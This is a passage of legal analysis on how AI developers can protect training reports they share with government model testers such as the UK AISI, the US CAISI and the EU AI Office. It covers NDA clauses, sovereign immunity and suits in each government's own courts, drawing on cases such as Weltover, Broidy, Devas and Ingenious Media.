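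After a second trial in *Spectrum Sciences and Software, Incorporated v. The United States*, Allegra (2011) awarded the company $1,211,754. Spectrum's expert had put the loss at at least $1,721,373, and the government's expert had put it at $477,008. The judge treated the information as an asset the company had lost, and asked what a buyer would have paid for it at the time of the breach, given the profits it might have earned from the coming contract. Spectrum therefore did not need to prove that it would have won the competition.

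The case shows that a company can win substantial damages when a government breaks a promise of secrecy, but a foreign AI developer is unlikely to do as well. Spectrum was suing its own government at home. It had internal emails, briefing slides and officials who admitted in court that they had used its information. It could also value its secret by reference to a particular purchase, whereas training methods aren't bought in fixed quantities at known prices. Nearly eight years passed between the draft specifications and the award, and most training methods would have lost their value in that time.

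### Where a valid NDA stops short

Even an enforceable NDA with a public body almost always allows disclosure that the law requires, whether under a freedom of information law, a court order or a demand from a legislature. Leaving this exception out would achieve little, because officials cannot use a contract to escape their statutory duties. The developer can still ask for enough warning to object to a disclosure.

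The same principle limits promises to destroy documents. Public records laws in both countries restrict what officials may destroy, and a report that a tester receives through its work may count as a public record. A developer that wants certainty can let officials read the report on the developer's own system instead of sending a copy.

English law also prevents the government from bargaining away its freedom to act in important public matters. In *Rederiaktiebolaget Amphitrite v The King* (1921), Swedish shipowners had obtained a British assurance during the First World War that their ship could leave port if it carried approved cargo. The government then refused to let it leave. The court held that the assurance was not an enforceable contract, while accepting that the government can bind itself in ordinary commercial dealings. An NDA for model testing looks fairly commercial, but if AISI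 breached one to warn other ministries that a model could help someone build a weapon, a court might well follow *Amphitrite*.

Onward sharing is a more common problem. If the NDA defines the recipient as "the Crown" or "the United States government", another department may not count as a third party. The British government's standard purchasing terms have allowed departments to pass a supplier's confidential information to other Crown bodies, and to disclose it where they reasonably think their public functions require it. A developer that accepts similar wording for testing has agreed to much of the sharing and disclosure it fears. Spectrum's CRADA had a similar term covering secrets that the company developed during the project. The government could use them for "government purposes" and share them in confidence.

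Testers may also share information across borders. NIST (2025) reported that CAISI evaluated OpenAI and Anthropic systems with AISI. An American developer that signs only with CAISI therefore needs either a direct agreement with AISI or a term requiring CAISI to obtain one before it shares anything.

An NDA with a testing institution does not automatically make its employees personally liable to the developer, and they may leave for a competitor. English law generally forbids former employees to use an old employer's trade secrets but lets them use their general skill and knowledge. The two are hard to separate for someone who has spent two years studying how different companies train models. Britain and America have also agreed to exchange staff between AISI and CAISI, under the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America*.

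A House of Commons committee raised a similar worry about another British public body, the research funding agency ARIA, when its chair, Matt Clifford, planned to keep that role while taking a senior job at Anthropic. The committee asked what would prevent the sharing of commercially valuable information obtained through the agency, though it did not allege that anyone had shared any. A developer could ask AISI the same question before sending it a document.

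### The training report, with an MoU and with an NDA

Suppose the foreign tester in the test case is AISI, and the only document between it and the US developer is a memorandum like OpenAI's. When the training report reaches a competitor, the developer has no contract claim, because both sides agreed in writing not to make a contract. The developer must instead rely on breach of confidence or trade secret law.

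The memorandum could help or hurt a claim for breach of confidence. It shows that the parties were exchanging sensitive material in a serious partnership, but DSIT could argue that they expected no legal duties of any kind. The developer probably has the stronger argument, since breach of confidence does not require a contract. A covering email that marked the report as confidential might help the developer more than the memorandum does. The lack of an NDA would also weaken a trade secret claim, which requires the developer to have taken reasonable steps to protect the report.

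If DSIT had signed an NDA limiting use of the report to safety testing by named AISI staff, the outcome would depend on how the report got out.

- If an official emailed it to the wrong address, DSIT broke the NDA. The developer still has to prove that the competitor's copy came from AISI.
- If AISI gave it to another department, and a consultant there passed it on, DSIT broke the NDA by sharing the report at all. Under an NDA with the whole Crown, it might not have.
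- If DSIT released it because an FOI law required it to, there was probably no breach, unless DSIT had promised to give notice and failed to.
- If a former employee took it to a new job, DSIT is liable only if it had promised to answer for former staff, or had failed to take a precaution that the NDA required.

If the developer proves a breach, an English court may be able to value the loss much as Allegra did. In *One Step v Morris-Garner* (2018), the UK Supreme Court accepted that damages for breaking a confidentiality agreement can be based on the fee the parties would reasonably have negotiated for release from the promise. That fee would be hard to set for a training method.

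The NDA improves the developer's position considerably, mainly by establishing what the tester was allowed to do. It does little to help prove who leaked the report, and it does not bind the competitor.

### Clauses worth asking for

A developer that wants more than a standard NDA should concentrate on these gaps.

| Clause | What it does |
|---|---|
| Proof of authority | Attaches the document that empowers the official to sign, which answers the objection that defeated Marx |
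| Broad definition of confidential information | Covers transcripts, scores and attack methods that the tester produces, as well as what the developer sends |
| Permitted purpose | Limits use to named safety and security tests, and rules out procurement, trade policy and competitive intelligence |
| Named recipients | Requires written consent before anyone else, including another department or government, sees the material, and makes each new recipient sign the same terms |
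| Personal undertakings | Makes each evaluator promise confidentiality directly to the developer, during and after government employment |
| Notice of compelled disclosure | Gives the developer a fixed number of days to object before a release that the law may require |
| Access records and marked copies | Requires the tester to log who opened each document and gives each reader a distinguishable copy, so that a leak can be traced |
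| Prompt notice of a breach | Obliges the tester to report a suspected leak within a day or two, while an injunction might still help |
| Return and destruction | Sets a date for returning or deleting material, with a signed certificate and a list of anything that records law obliges the tester to keep |
| Survival | Keeps the duties in force for as long as the information remains secret, even if testing ends or the institution closes |
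| Remedies | States that the developer can claim damages and may seek an injunction, and avoids a Spectrum-style clause on costs |

AISI may object to the access records because it does not want developers to learn its testing methods. It could keep the records itself and let an outsider both sides accept inspect them after a suspected leak. That would give the developer evidence without revealing the tests.

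Compensation is harder to negotiate. A clause could fix a sum for each serious breach so that experts need not argue over the size of the loss, though an English court would not enforce a sum out of all proportion to the interest it protects. US officials generally cannot promise to cover unlimited losses, because federal law forbids them to commit money that Congress has not provided. British departments usually need Treasury approval for large or unusual liabilities. A developer that insists on a billion-dollar guarantee will therefore probably get no agreement.

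The terms on recipients, records and prompt notice deserve the most negotiating effort because they make a leak less likely and easier to trace, which helps even if the developer never sues. The remedies clause is less useful until the developer knows which court would apply it, so the same negotiation should cover the choice of court or arbitration and a waiver of immunity.

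## Whether a developer can sue a foreign tester at home

An American developer can sue a foreign government in an American court only if its claim fits one of a few exceptions to sovereign immunity. If the tester has signed a clause giving up immunity or agreeing to arbitrate, the claim probably fits. Otherwise, the developer must persuade a judge that testing its model was a commercial activity, which is plausible for AISI and much less so for the AI Office. The sceptic's premise that foreign testers are immune is therefore roughly right only for testers that have signed no such clause.

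### The American rule and its exceptions

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act of 1976 (FSIA), in Title 28 of the U.S. Code, provides the only basis for a civil suit against a foreign state in US courts. The Act also treats a state's agencies and majority-owned companies as foreign states. AISI has no legal personality of its own, so a developer that sues over AISI's conduct is suing the United Kingdom.

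The developer has to find an exception to the foreign state's immunity for each claim separately. Collins (2020), in *Broidy Capital Management, LLC v. State of Qatar*, rejected the idea that an exception for one claim allows the rest of the lawsuit to proceed. A developer that alleges breach of contract, theft of trade secrets and computer misuse might therefore be left with only the contract claim.

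| Exception | What the developer must show | Main difficulty after a leak |
|---|---|---|
| Waiver | The state gave up its immunity, expressly or by implication | The tester may refuse to sign a waiver, and courts rarely infer one |
| Commercial activity | The claim rests on commercial activity with a listed link to the United States | Testing may count as a government function, and the leak may have happened abroad |
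| Torts in the United States | A wrongful act by the state or its staff caused injury, or loss of property, in the United States | The whole wrong must usually occur there, and policy decisions are exempt |
| Arbitration | The state agreed to arbitrate, and usually that a treaty covers the award | It needs a clause agreed in advance |

### Waiver and arbitration clauses

An express waiver is the simplest way to overcome immunity, and a state can withdraw it only as the waiver allows. Implied waivers are much less dependable. In *Eckert International v. Fiji* (1994), a federal appeals court found an implied waiver in a contract that chose Virginia law, but an NDA with AISI would more naturally choose English law, which would not imply a waiver in American courts.

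AISI may well refuse to submit to a court in California. It might accept arbitration more readily, since neither side has to appear before the other country's judges and the hearing can be private. Privacy also suits the developer, which would otherwise have to discuss its training method in open court. But an arbitral tribunal gets its power from the parties' agreement, so it generally cannot give orders to the competitor that now has the report.

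Recent litigation over an Indian satellite contract has made arbitration clauses more useful. In 2005 Antrix, a company wholly owned by India, agreed to lease satellite capacity to a private firm called Devas. Antrix cancelled the agreement in 2011, citing a government policy decision. A tribunal awarded Devas $562.5 million in 2015, and in 2018 Devas asked a federal court in Washington State to confirm the award, which would turn it into an enforceable court judgment.

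An appeals court ruled for Antrix because the company had too few contacts with the United States, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling in June 2025. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rejects Additional “Minimum Contacts” Requirement For Personal Jurisdiction* (2025), written by the winning side's lawyers, says that under the Supreme Court's ruling, a court has jurisdiction over a foreign state whenever an immunity exception applies and the claimant has served the papers properly. According to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Supreme Court Remands CC/Devas v. Antrix* (2025), the contacts argument was so weak that Antrix did not defend it before the justices.

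The case then went back to the Ninth Circuit, which held in *Devas Multimedia Private Limited v. Antrix Corp. Ltd* (August 2026) that the arbitration exception requires no commercial link between the dispute and the United States. The court also held that Antrix could not have the case dismissed on the ground that India was a more convenient place to hear it. The judges assumed, without deciding, that a state-owned company has a constitutional right to due process, and found that hearing the case was reasonable even so.

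So a developer with an arbitral award against the UK would not have to show that AISI had done anything in America. But collecting the money could still take years. Devas is still in court eleven years after its award. The arbitration had its legal seat in New Delhi, and Indian courts have since set the award aside. A trial judge in Washington must now decide what difference that makes. A developer should be wary of accepting a seat in the tester's own country, because that country's courts could then annul the award.

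### When a government acts commercially

A developer without either clause will rely mainly on the commercial exception. Its claim must be based on commercial activity that the foreign state carries on in the United States, an act there connected with the state's commercial activity elsewhere, or an act abroad that is connected with commercial activity abroad and has a direct effect in the United States. Jamshidi argues in *The Political Economy of Foreign Sovereign Immunity* that judges have interpreted these terms in ways that favour companies over individuals, which is mildly encouraging for an AI developer.

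In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that whether an act is commercial under the FSIA depends on its nature, not its purpose. Argentina had issued bonds to deal with a currency crisis, then put off paying them. It argued that managing a national debt crisis was a sovereign task. The Court disagreed because private companies issue bonds too, so Argentina had acted as a private player in the market rather than as its regulator. The delay also had a direct effect in the United States, because the bondholders had chosen New York as the place of payment.

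The developer must also identify the conduct on which its claim rests. Scott Nelson, recruited in the United States to work at a Saudi state hospital, reported safety defects and alleged that Saudi police then jailed and beat him. In *Saudi Arabia v. Nelson* (1993), the Court accepted that hiring may be commercial but held that Nelson was suing over the detention and beatings, which were an exercise of police power. *OBB Personenverkehr v. Sachs* (2015) applied similar reasoning to an accident. Carol Sachs bought a rail pass from a travel agent in Massachusetts and fell onto the tracks in Innsbruck. The Court said that the suit was essentially about what happened in Austria, and that selling the pass in America did not bring the claim within the exception.

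A developer therefore can't sue in a California court over a leak in London just because the two sides first met in San Francisco.

### Why BP got into court and Broidy did not

Two trade secret cases against foreign states had opposite results. In one, BP Chemicals, an English company, sued SOPO, a chemical firm wholly owned by the Chinese government, over a process for making acetic acid. SOPO had hired another firm, SPECO, to design and build a plant. SPECO sent specifications, some of which reproduced BP's typing errors, to specialist American suppliers that had previously worked from BP's documents.

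The trial judge first dismissed the case because SOPO had acquired nothing in the United States. In 2002 the appeals court revived it, reasoning that state trade secret law treats disclosure and use as wrongs separate from acquisition. BP then discovered that SOPO had not controlled SPECO, so BP had to rely on what SOPO's own people had done. At least twenty of them had visited at least eleven American suppliers between 1994 and 1996, where they inspected and tested equipment built from the stolen designs. *BP Chemicals Ltd. v. Jiangsu Sopo Corporation (Group) Ltd* (Bye, 2005) held that this was enough to let the case continue, ten years after BP had first learned of the copying.

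Elliott Broidy, an American investor and critic of Qatar, alleged that Qatari agents hacked the servers of his Los Angeles firm thousands of times in early 2018 and passed what they found to newspapers. He sued Qatar on claims that included theft of trade secrets. The court assumed that all his allegations were true and still found Qatar immune. Qatar had earlier hired a New York public relations firm, which allegedly helped spread the documents. The court reasoned that hiring the firm may have been commercial, but that Broidy was suing over the hacking and leaking, and market participants do not typically spy for governments.

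SOPO and Qatar both counted as states under the FSIA, so the difference lies in how the information was used. SOPO's people used BP's secrets while buying equipment, an ordinary activity for a chemical company, whereas Qatar used Broidy's documents to embarrass a political opponent. Collins noted that Broidy had not alleged any commercial use, and contrasted the case with one in which a state steals a commercial rival's secrets and uses them against that rival. A developer therefore needs to know where its report went. The case would look more like BP's if a foreign government passed the report to a national AI company that competes with the developer, and more like Broidy's if officials only read it to form a view about AI risk.

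But *BP Chemicals* is now a weaker precedent. Bye relied on a rule that only one element of a claim has to involve commercial activity in the United States, and the Supreme Court rejected that rule in *Sachs*. BP might still win today, because it was complaining about the use of its secrets at American factories, but SOPO would have a better argument than it did then that the real wrong was the copying in China.

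### The tort exception

Broidy also relied on the exception for torts in the United States, which allows claims for money but not for an injunction. The Supreme Court has said that this exception covers only torts committed on American territory, and the appeals court in California requires at least one entire tort to occur in the United States. The lawyers argued over whether hacking from Doha into a server in Los Angeles qualifies. Collins did not decide that question, because the FSIA also excludes claims about discretionary decisions, even when officials abuse their discretion.

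The reasoning on discretion may help an AI developer. An official has no discretion to break a binding rule, but Collins looked to the foreign state's own law to decide which rules were binding, and both sides agreed that Qatar's laws against hacking and theft did not bind agents following orders. Collins distinguished an earlier case, *Liu v. Republic of China*, where the exclusion did not apply because a Taiwanese official had ordered an assassination in violation of Taiwanese law. An AISI employee who leaks a training report has probably broken British rules, and the UK would find it hard to call that a policy decision. An official who emails the report to the wrong person has not made a policy decision either. But if the email went from London to another address in Europe, the developer would still have to show that the whole tort occurred in the United States.

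### Whether safety testing is commercial

No court appears to have decided whether a government that tests an AI model is engaged in commerce. A developer can argue that it is, because AISI does much the same work as private evaluators. Evaluators such as METR test unreleased models for their developers, which involves signing NDAs, sending prompts to a model, and writing up the results. AISI's aim is public safety, but under *Weltover* judges must disregard purpose. It should not matter that AISI makes no profit either, since some private evaluators are nonprofits.

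The UK would instead describe the same activity as AISI assessing threats to national security, partly with knowledge that only governments have, and would say that no company does this in the market. *MOL v. Bangladesh* (1984) shows how much the description matters. Bangladesh had an agreement that let an American company capture and export rhesus monkeys, and then cancelled it. Although the agreement had terms and obligations much like any contract, the appeals court found Bangladesh immune because only a government can grant and revoke a licence to export a natural resource.

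The developer probably has the stronger argument when testing is voluntary and it sues for breach of an NDA. Any company can promise to keep a document secret, and AISI could not have obtained the report without making that promise. A claim that AISI misused the report is weaker if it is not based on an NDA. A claim arising from a compelled evaluation is weaker still, because the AI Office can order a developer to give access to its model and fine it for refusing, which no private evaluator can do. In *Weltover*'s terms, the office acts as the regulator of a market and not as a player in it.

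### The training report in three settings

Suppose first that AISI's staff read the report in San Francisco, where the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) announced plans for an office. If an employee there, working under an NDA with DSIT, discloses the report to a competitor's engineer nearby, both the agreement and the breach have a clear connection with the United States. *BP Chemicals, Ltd. v. Jiangsu Sopo Corp*, a case note in a Tulane law journal, observed that courts had not considered one or two contacts "substantial" enough for the commercial exception. A permanent office should easily be enough. The developer could also try the tort exception, since the whole wrong happened in California. But if the employee sold the report for personal gain, the UK would argue that the sale was outside the scope of employment, and the FSIA makes a state liable only for what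 its staff do within that scope.

If the employee leaks the report from London instead, the San Francisco office helps the developer's case much less. The developer would have to show that the breach had a direct effect in the United States, and courts generally don't accept an American company's financial loss as enough. The NDA could address this by requiring AISI to keep the report in San Francisco and return it there. Failing to return it would then resemble Argentina's failure to pay in New York. A judge might think the term artificial, but it would be easy to include.

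A compelled EU evaluation is the worst case for a developer. The EU is not a state, but that is unlikely to help the developer. In *European Community v. RJR Nabisco* (2014), an appeals court in New York treated the EU's predecessor as an agency or instrumentality of foreign states. The issue there was whether a US court could hear the Community's own lawsuit, and the Supreme Court later reversed the judgment on other grounds, so the question is not fully settled. A US court might instead treat the EU as an international organisation. Organisations that the president designates under a 1945 statute have the same immunity as foreign states, as the Supreme Court held in *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019). On either basis, the developer has almost no prospect of suing at home if an official in Brussels mishandles the report, because the official was carrying out regulation outside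 the United States and there was no contract or waiver of immunity.

In the last setting, AISI passes the report to GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, in breach of an NDA that limited it to safety testing. This is plausible because GCHQ's director sat on AISI's advisory board in 2024. The developer can argue that DSIT broke a commercial promise and that its reasons don't matter. The UK would reply that sharing information with an intelligence agency is the kind of act that only a state performs, and that everything happened in Britain. A claim based on GCHQ's own use of the report would be harder, because GCHQ promised the developer nothing and, under *Broidy*, collecting foreign intelligence is sovereign conduct. An express waiver covering the whole Crown would answer both objections, though a government is least likely to waive immunity for its intelligence agencies.

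### Officials, contractors and state-owned rivals

A developer that can't sue the state may still be able to sue the people involved. UC Davis School of Law's *NSO Group Loses Immunity Claim at the Ninth Circuit* summarises the starting point, *Samantar v. Yousuf* (2010). The claimants alleged torture by forces under the command of Mohamed Ali Samantar, a former Somali prime minister living in Virginia. The Supreme Court held that the FSIA does not cover foreign officials, who must instead rely on judge-made immunity rules. These rules usually protect what officials did on the state's behalf, and courts also pay attention to the State Department's opinion.

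An evaluator who shared the training report on a manager's instructions would probably be immune. One who sold it would not be immune, but probably could not pay for the damage. The developer would also need a court with jurisdiction over the evaluator. The *Devas* ruling concerned foreign states, not individuals, and someone who has always worked in London may have no relevant connection with California.

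Contractors are better targets for a lawsuit than the foreign governments they work for. In 2019, WhatsApp sued NSO Group, an Israeli company that sells Pegasus spyware to governments, for using WhatsApp's servers to reach about 1,400 phones. NSO claimed immunity because its customers were states. In *WhatsApp v. NSO Group Technologies* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that companies can get immunity only under the FSIA, so a company that is not itself a "foreign state" gets none. The Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, according to *Landmark summary judgment decision for Meta and WhatsApp*, by WhatsApp's lawyers at Davis Polk. Other courts may still grant contractors immunity. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), an appeals court in Virginia gave immunity to a security firm that had followed Saudi Arabia's orders.

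A jury awarded WhatsApp damages in 2025, but Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive part from $167.3 million to $4 million. She also ordered NSO to stop targeting WhatsApp's users, according to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*. In December 2025 the court refused to suspend that order during an appeal, and Mealey's *Stay Of Injunction Pending Appeal Denied In Meta Fraud Suit* (2025) put the final judgment at $4,447,190. NSO has appealed on liability, the injunction and damages, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026), and was still filing arguments in August 2026, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

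WhatsApp also asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt for new attacks, but the judge refused in October 2026. Smalley (2026), in *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, reported that WhatsApp had withheld details of how it detected the attacks because it feared teaching other attackers to avoid detection. Hamilton called this a calculated risk and found the remaining evidence insufficient. Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 for a similar reason. An AI developer would face the same choice, since it can't prove that a competitor copied its training method without describing the method in some detail. BP's complaint, for example, described its secrets over four pages.

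Even a contractor with no immunity may avoid a trial. Broidy also sued the American consultants who allegedly helped Qatar, but the trial judge in California dismissed them because the court had no jurisdiction over them. Journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in California as well. A judge dismissed their case for a second time in September 2026, and they plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. A developer's most promising defendant of this kind would be an American expert appointed by the AI Office, because the developer could sue that person or firm where it is based.

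If a state-owned competitor ends up with the report, US prosecutors may also be able to bring charges. Pangang, a Chinese metals group, was charged with conspiring to steal DuPont's process for making a white pigment. It claimed immunity because China ultimately owned and controlled it. National Law Review's *Paint It White* (2025) explains why the claim failed. Since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, judge-made law has governed immunity from prosecution instead of the FSIA, and the appeals court held that a state-owned company is immune only if it also performs functions like those of a government agency. AISI clearly performs such functions, so the ruling helps against a rival that received the report but not against the tester. The decision to prosecute also belongs to prosecutors, not the developer.

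### A British developer suing the United States

In the reverse case, a London developer gives its training report to CAISI and the report leaks in Washington. Under the State Immunity Act 1978, the United States is presumed immune in British courts. The Act's exceptions overlap with the American ones but differ in ways that matter when the claim is about a secret.

The exception for commercial transactions covers any contract for the supply of goods or services. A developer that gives CAISI access to its model can argue that it is supplying a service, in which case it may not need to prove that testing is commercial in any wider sense. The Act also removes immunity for most contractual obligations that a state must perform at least partly in the UK, so a term requiring CAISI to return the report to London could also help. An NDA does not waive immunity merely by choosing English law, as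 the Act expressly provides.

Without a contract, the developer would have to show that CAISI was not exercising sovereign authority, and *Holland v Lampen-Wolfe* (2000) is discouraging. A civilian lecturer who taught American personnel at a base in Yorkshire sued a US official for libel over a memo criticising the course. The House of Lords upheld immunity under the older judge-made rules, which still govern visiting forces, because educating those personnel was part of running the base. The judges looked at the whole setting, and a court that did the same with a national security evaluation might easily reach a similar result.

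The Act's tort exception doesn't help, because it covers only death, personal injury and damage to tangible property. Its intellectual property exception covers infringements in the UK of patents, trademarks, designs, plant breeders' rights and copyright. It doesn't mention confidential information or trade secrets, and a court probably would not add them. Three years later, Parliament defined intellectual property for a different purpose in the Senior Courts Act 1981 and expressly included "technical or commercial information", so it could have included such material in the earlier Act if it had wanted to.

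Copyright gives the developer a limited way to sue. The report is a written work, so a US official who had it copied in London without permission might infringe the copyright. But copyright protects the report's wording, not the method it describes, and the exception doesn't cover copying in Washington.

British courts are also more restricted in what they can order, because the 1978 Act bars injunctions against a foreign state unless it has agreed in writing. A London developer should therefore ask CAISI for separate written consent to injunctions, since a general submission to the English courts would not be enough. The claimant must also serve its papers through the Foreign Office, and the other state then has at least two months to respond, during which the secret could spread.

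### Collecting a judgment

Even if the American developer wins, British property in the United States is separately immune from seizure, and a waiver of immunity from suit does not remove that immunity. As the Ninth Circuit explained in *Devas*, a successful claimant can seize only commercial property. When the defendant is the state itself, the property must usually also be connected with the claim. That requirement does not apply if the state has waived immunity from seizure or if the judgment confirms an arbitral award, which is another reason to want those clauses. The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects embassies from seizure. The remaining property connected with AISI might be little more than some office furniture and computers in San Francisco.

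Taking the judgment to London would probably not help, because the British statute on recognising foreign judgments against states does not cover judgments against the United Kingdom. A London developer with a judgment against the United States would also have trouble collecting. It could seize only property in commercial use, and if the US ambassador certified that the property was not in commercial use, the court would accept this unless the developer proved otherwise.

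Governments such as those of Britain and the United States often pay judgments voluntarily, partly because they want others to honour judgments in their favour. A private defendant may be no more likely to pay. BP won a $16 million default judgment against SPECO, which later ceased to exist.

When a government refuses to pay, seizing its assets is slow and uncertain. Creditors who held defaulted Argentine bonds persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy ship in 2012, but an international tribunal ordered its release within weeks. Argentina settled in 2016, after a New York court barred it from paying its other bondholders unless it also paid these creditors. That order worked because Argentina needed access to international credit markets. An AI developer's only comparable leverage against the UK is withholding its next model.

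## What the tester's own courts can provide

Foreign-state immunity does not apply in a government's own courts, so a developer that can't sue over AISI's conduct in California can still sue in London. Britain, the United States and the EU all allow suits against themselves in their own courts, and generally let foreign companies bring them. The developer has a fair chance of some compensation if it can prove the leak came from the tester. Its chance of blocking a disclosure in advance varies more among the three, and is probably best against the EU's AI Office.

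### Suing the British government

The *Crown Proceedings Act 1947* lets people sue the Crown for breach of contract and for wrongs committed by its staff. A developer with an NDA would sue DSIT for breaking it. Without one, the developer would rely mainly on breach of confidence and would have to meet Judge Megarry's three-part test from *Coco v A. N. Clark (Engineers)* (1969). In that case, an inventor had discussed his moped engine with a manufacturer that later made its own.

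- Confidential information must be neither public nor trivial. A training report qualifies easily, unless the developer has already published the method.
- A duty of confidence arises if a reasonable person in the recipient's place would have realised that the information came in confidence. A tester that had asked for unreleased technical documents could hardly deny this.
- The unauthorised use or disclosure must be to the supplier's detriment. Later judges have doubted whether detriment is always necessary, but a developer whose rival has the report can show it anyway.

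The government could still argue that the public interest justified the disclosure, for example because it needed to warn people about a dangerous capability. That defence would rarely justify giving a training method to a competitor.

The claim also depends on how the report got out. It probably succeeds if an official emailed the report to the wrong person, because that is a disclosure, but probably fails if hackers stole it from AISI's servers. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), the High Court struck out a customer's claim for breach of confidence against a retailer that criminals had hacked, because the retailer had not itself disclosed or misused anything. A developer worried about theft therefore needs an NDA with a security clause.

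A developer would also find it difficult to hold DSIT liable for an employee's deliberate leak. In *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020), an auditor with a grudge put the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues online. The UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket was not liable, because he was pursuing a private vendetta and not his employer's business. DSIT would rely on that decision if an evaluator sold the report.

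The best precedent for a developer is a tax case. In June 2012 David Hartnett, the senior tax official at HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), gave two journalists from The Times an off-the-record interview at their request (Tench, 2016, *Case Comment*). He discussed Patrick McKenna, whose company Ingenious Media promoted film investment schemes, and supplied a figure for the tax that investors had avoided. A week later the newspaper published the figure and quoted a "senior Revenue official".

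McKenna and Ingenious Media lost in two lower courts, which asked only whether Hartnett had acted rationally and for a legitimate purpose, but won unanimously in the UK Supreme Court. According to the court's summary of *R (on the application of Ingenious Media Holdings plc and another)* (2016), judges must decide for themselves whether a public body broke a confidence. The court rejected the excuses that Hartnett had spoken off the record and had not expected his remarks to be published, and that HMRC wanted good relations with the press. HMRC also relied on a statute that let it disclose information for the purposes of its functions, but the judges read this as covering only what was reasonably necessary.

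An AISI official who described a training method to a journalist "in confidence" would be in much the same position as Hartnett. HMRC had a statutory duty of secrecy, but the judges approached the case through the ordinary law of confidence, which also binds other public bodies. They said that a public body generally owes its duty of confidence to the person who supplied the information or to whom it relates. That wording may help a developer protect results that AISI produced itself, though the case did not concern such results.

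### Stopping a British disclosure

Section 21 of the Crown Proceedings Act 1947 forbids courts to grant an injunction against the Crown in civil proceedings, or against one of its officers if the effect would be the same. A court may instead declare the parties' rights. Departments normally respect a declaration, but ignoring one is not contempt of court. Parliament has lifted the bar on injunctions for some procurement disputes, most recently through the Procurement Act 2023. A developer that lets AISI test a model is not bidding for a public contract, so that exception is unlikely to help it.

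A developer can avoid the bar by seeking judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully. In *M v Home Office* (1993), the House of Lords held that judges in these cases can grant injunctions, including temporary ones, against ministers and can hold a minister who disobeys in contempt. A judge can deal with an urgent application within a day or two. The claimant must bring the claim promptly, and in any case within three months.

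An NDA may make it harder for a developer to seek judicial review, because DSIT could say that a broken NDA is an ordinary contract dispute and does not belong there. The developer should therefore argue that the disclosure would be an unlawful use of official power as well as a breach of contract. Ingenious Media got its complaint heard in judicial review, but only after The Times had published.

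The bar protects only the Crown and its officers, so the developer can seek an ordinary injunction against the competitor, or against an evaluator who has left AISI and taken the report.

### Suing the United States for a leak

American law divides claims against the federal government between different statutes and courts, and a developer that sues under the wrong statute or in the wrong court can lose years. The Trade Secrets Act makes unauthorised disclosure by federal employees a crime, but as the U.S. Department of Justice explains, the Supreme Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* that the Act gives companies no right to sue.

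The usual claim for an accidental leak is under the Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA), which makes the United States liable for its employees' wrongs under the law of the state where they happened. Jerome Stevens, a small New York drug company, sued under the act after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put its manufacturing secrets online, including the order in which to combine the ingredients. The agency posted them the day after it approved the company's thyroid drug in August 2000. The company noticed in December, and the last of the material came down in late January.

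Jerome Stevens sought more than $1.3 billion. The government argued that the company's losses really came from a separate FDA decision to let rivals keep selling unapproved versions of the drug. The FTCA excludes claims over such policy choices, so the trial judge dismissed the case. In the D.C. Circuit's *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (2005), Judge Rogers reinstated the claims over the publication of the company's trade secrets. Publishing them could have harmed the company even without the other decision, and both sides seemed to accept that publication was not a policy choice, because federal law forbids it. The FTCA also excludes certain intentional wrongs, but misappropriation of trade secrets is not among them.

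The ruling let the case proceed but did not decide whether the company was owed anything. The FDA said it had checked rivals' applications and found that none had used the secrets. Rogers called this claim irrelevant at that early stage, but it would matter a great deal at trial. An AI developer could have the same problem, since it may be unclear how many competitors, if any, benefited from a report that was on a public website for five months.

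Foreign developers face an additional obstacle because the FTCA excludes claims that arise in a foreign country. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered abroad, even if the wrongful act took place in the United States. A London developer would have to argue that it suffered its injury in the United States, where the leak happened and perhaps where the competitor is, rather than in London, where its accounts show the loss. The FTCA also excludes wrongs by independent contractors, which CAISI might use for testing.

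### Contract claims and the reciprocity rule

If the tester's duty comes from a contract, the developer normally has to sue in the US Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court. US Marine, a Louisiana boatbuilder, learned this only after winning its case in another court. The Navy had given detailed drawings of a special-operations boat to contractors working for a rival, despite stamps on the drawings restricting their use. US Marine sued under the FTCA for $63.55 million. The trial judge found the Navy liable but found no proof of lost profits or unjust enrichment, and awarded about $1.45 million as a reasonable royalty.

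The Fifth Circuit (2012) threw out the award. It accepted that the FTCA covers trade secret claims, but held that the Navy's duty in this case came from its contracts and that US Marine had sued in the wrong court. Those contracts were with US Marine's business partner, so US Marine might have no contract claim either. The Federal Circuit, in *United States Marine, Inc. v. United States* (2013), found the transfer of the case hard to justify from the wording of the statutes alone, but let it stand because it was not clearly wrong, so the company had to start again five years after filing its suit.

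Filing in both courts is possible but risky. Akin Gump's *Warp Speed to Two Forums* (2026) describes a patent case in which the Court of Federal Claims kept jurisdiction because the company had sued there before filing a parallel suit elsewhere. A developer unsure which claim it has would probably be safer suing in that court first.

A foreign developer must also satisfy a reciprocity rule. Under the U.S. Code's *Aliens' privilege to sue*, citizens of another country may sue in the Court of Federal Claims only if that country lets Americans sue its government in its own courts. This should rarely be a problem, since the U.S. Supreme Court held in *United States v. O'Keefe* (1870) that British subjects qualified even though the Crown could at the time refuse permission for a suit against it.

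In *Ferreiro v. United States* (2003), the Federal Circuit went further and revived a suit by Cubans seeking American military pensions. The State Department had said that political interference made it hard for Americans to sue Cuba in Cuban courts. The court said this was not enough to end the suit, because Cubans might face the same interference. The test is whether a country treats Americans as it treats its own citizens, and a British or French developer should pass it easily.

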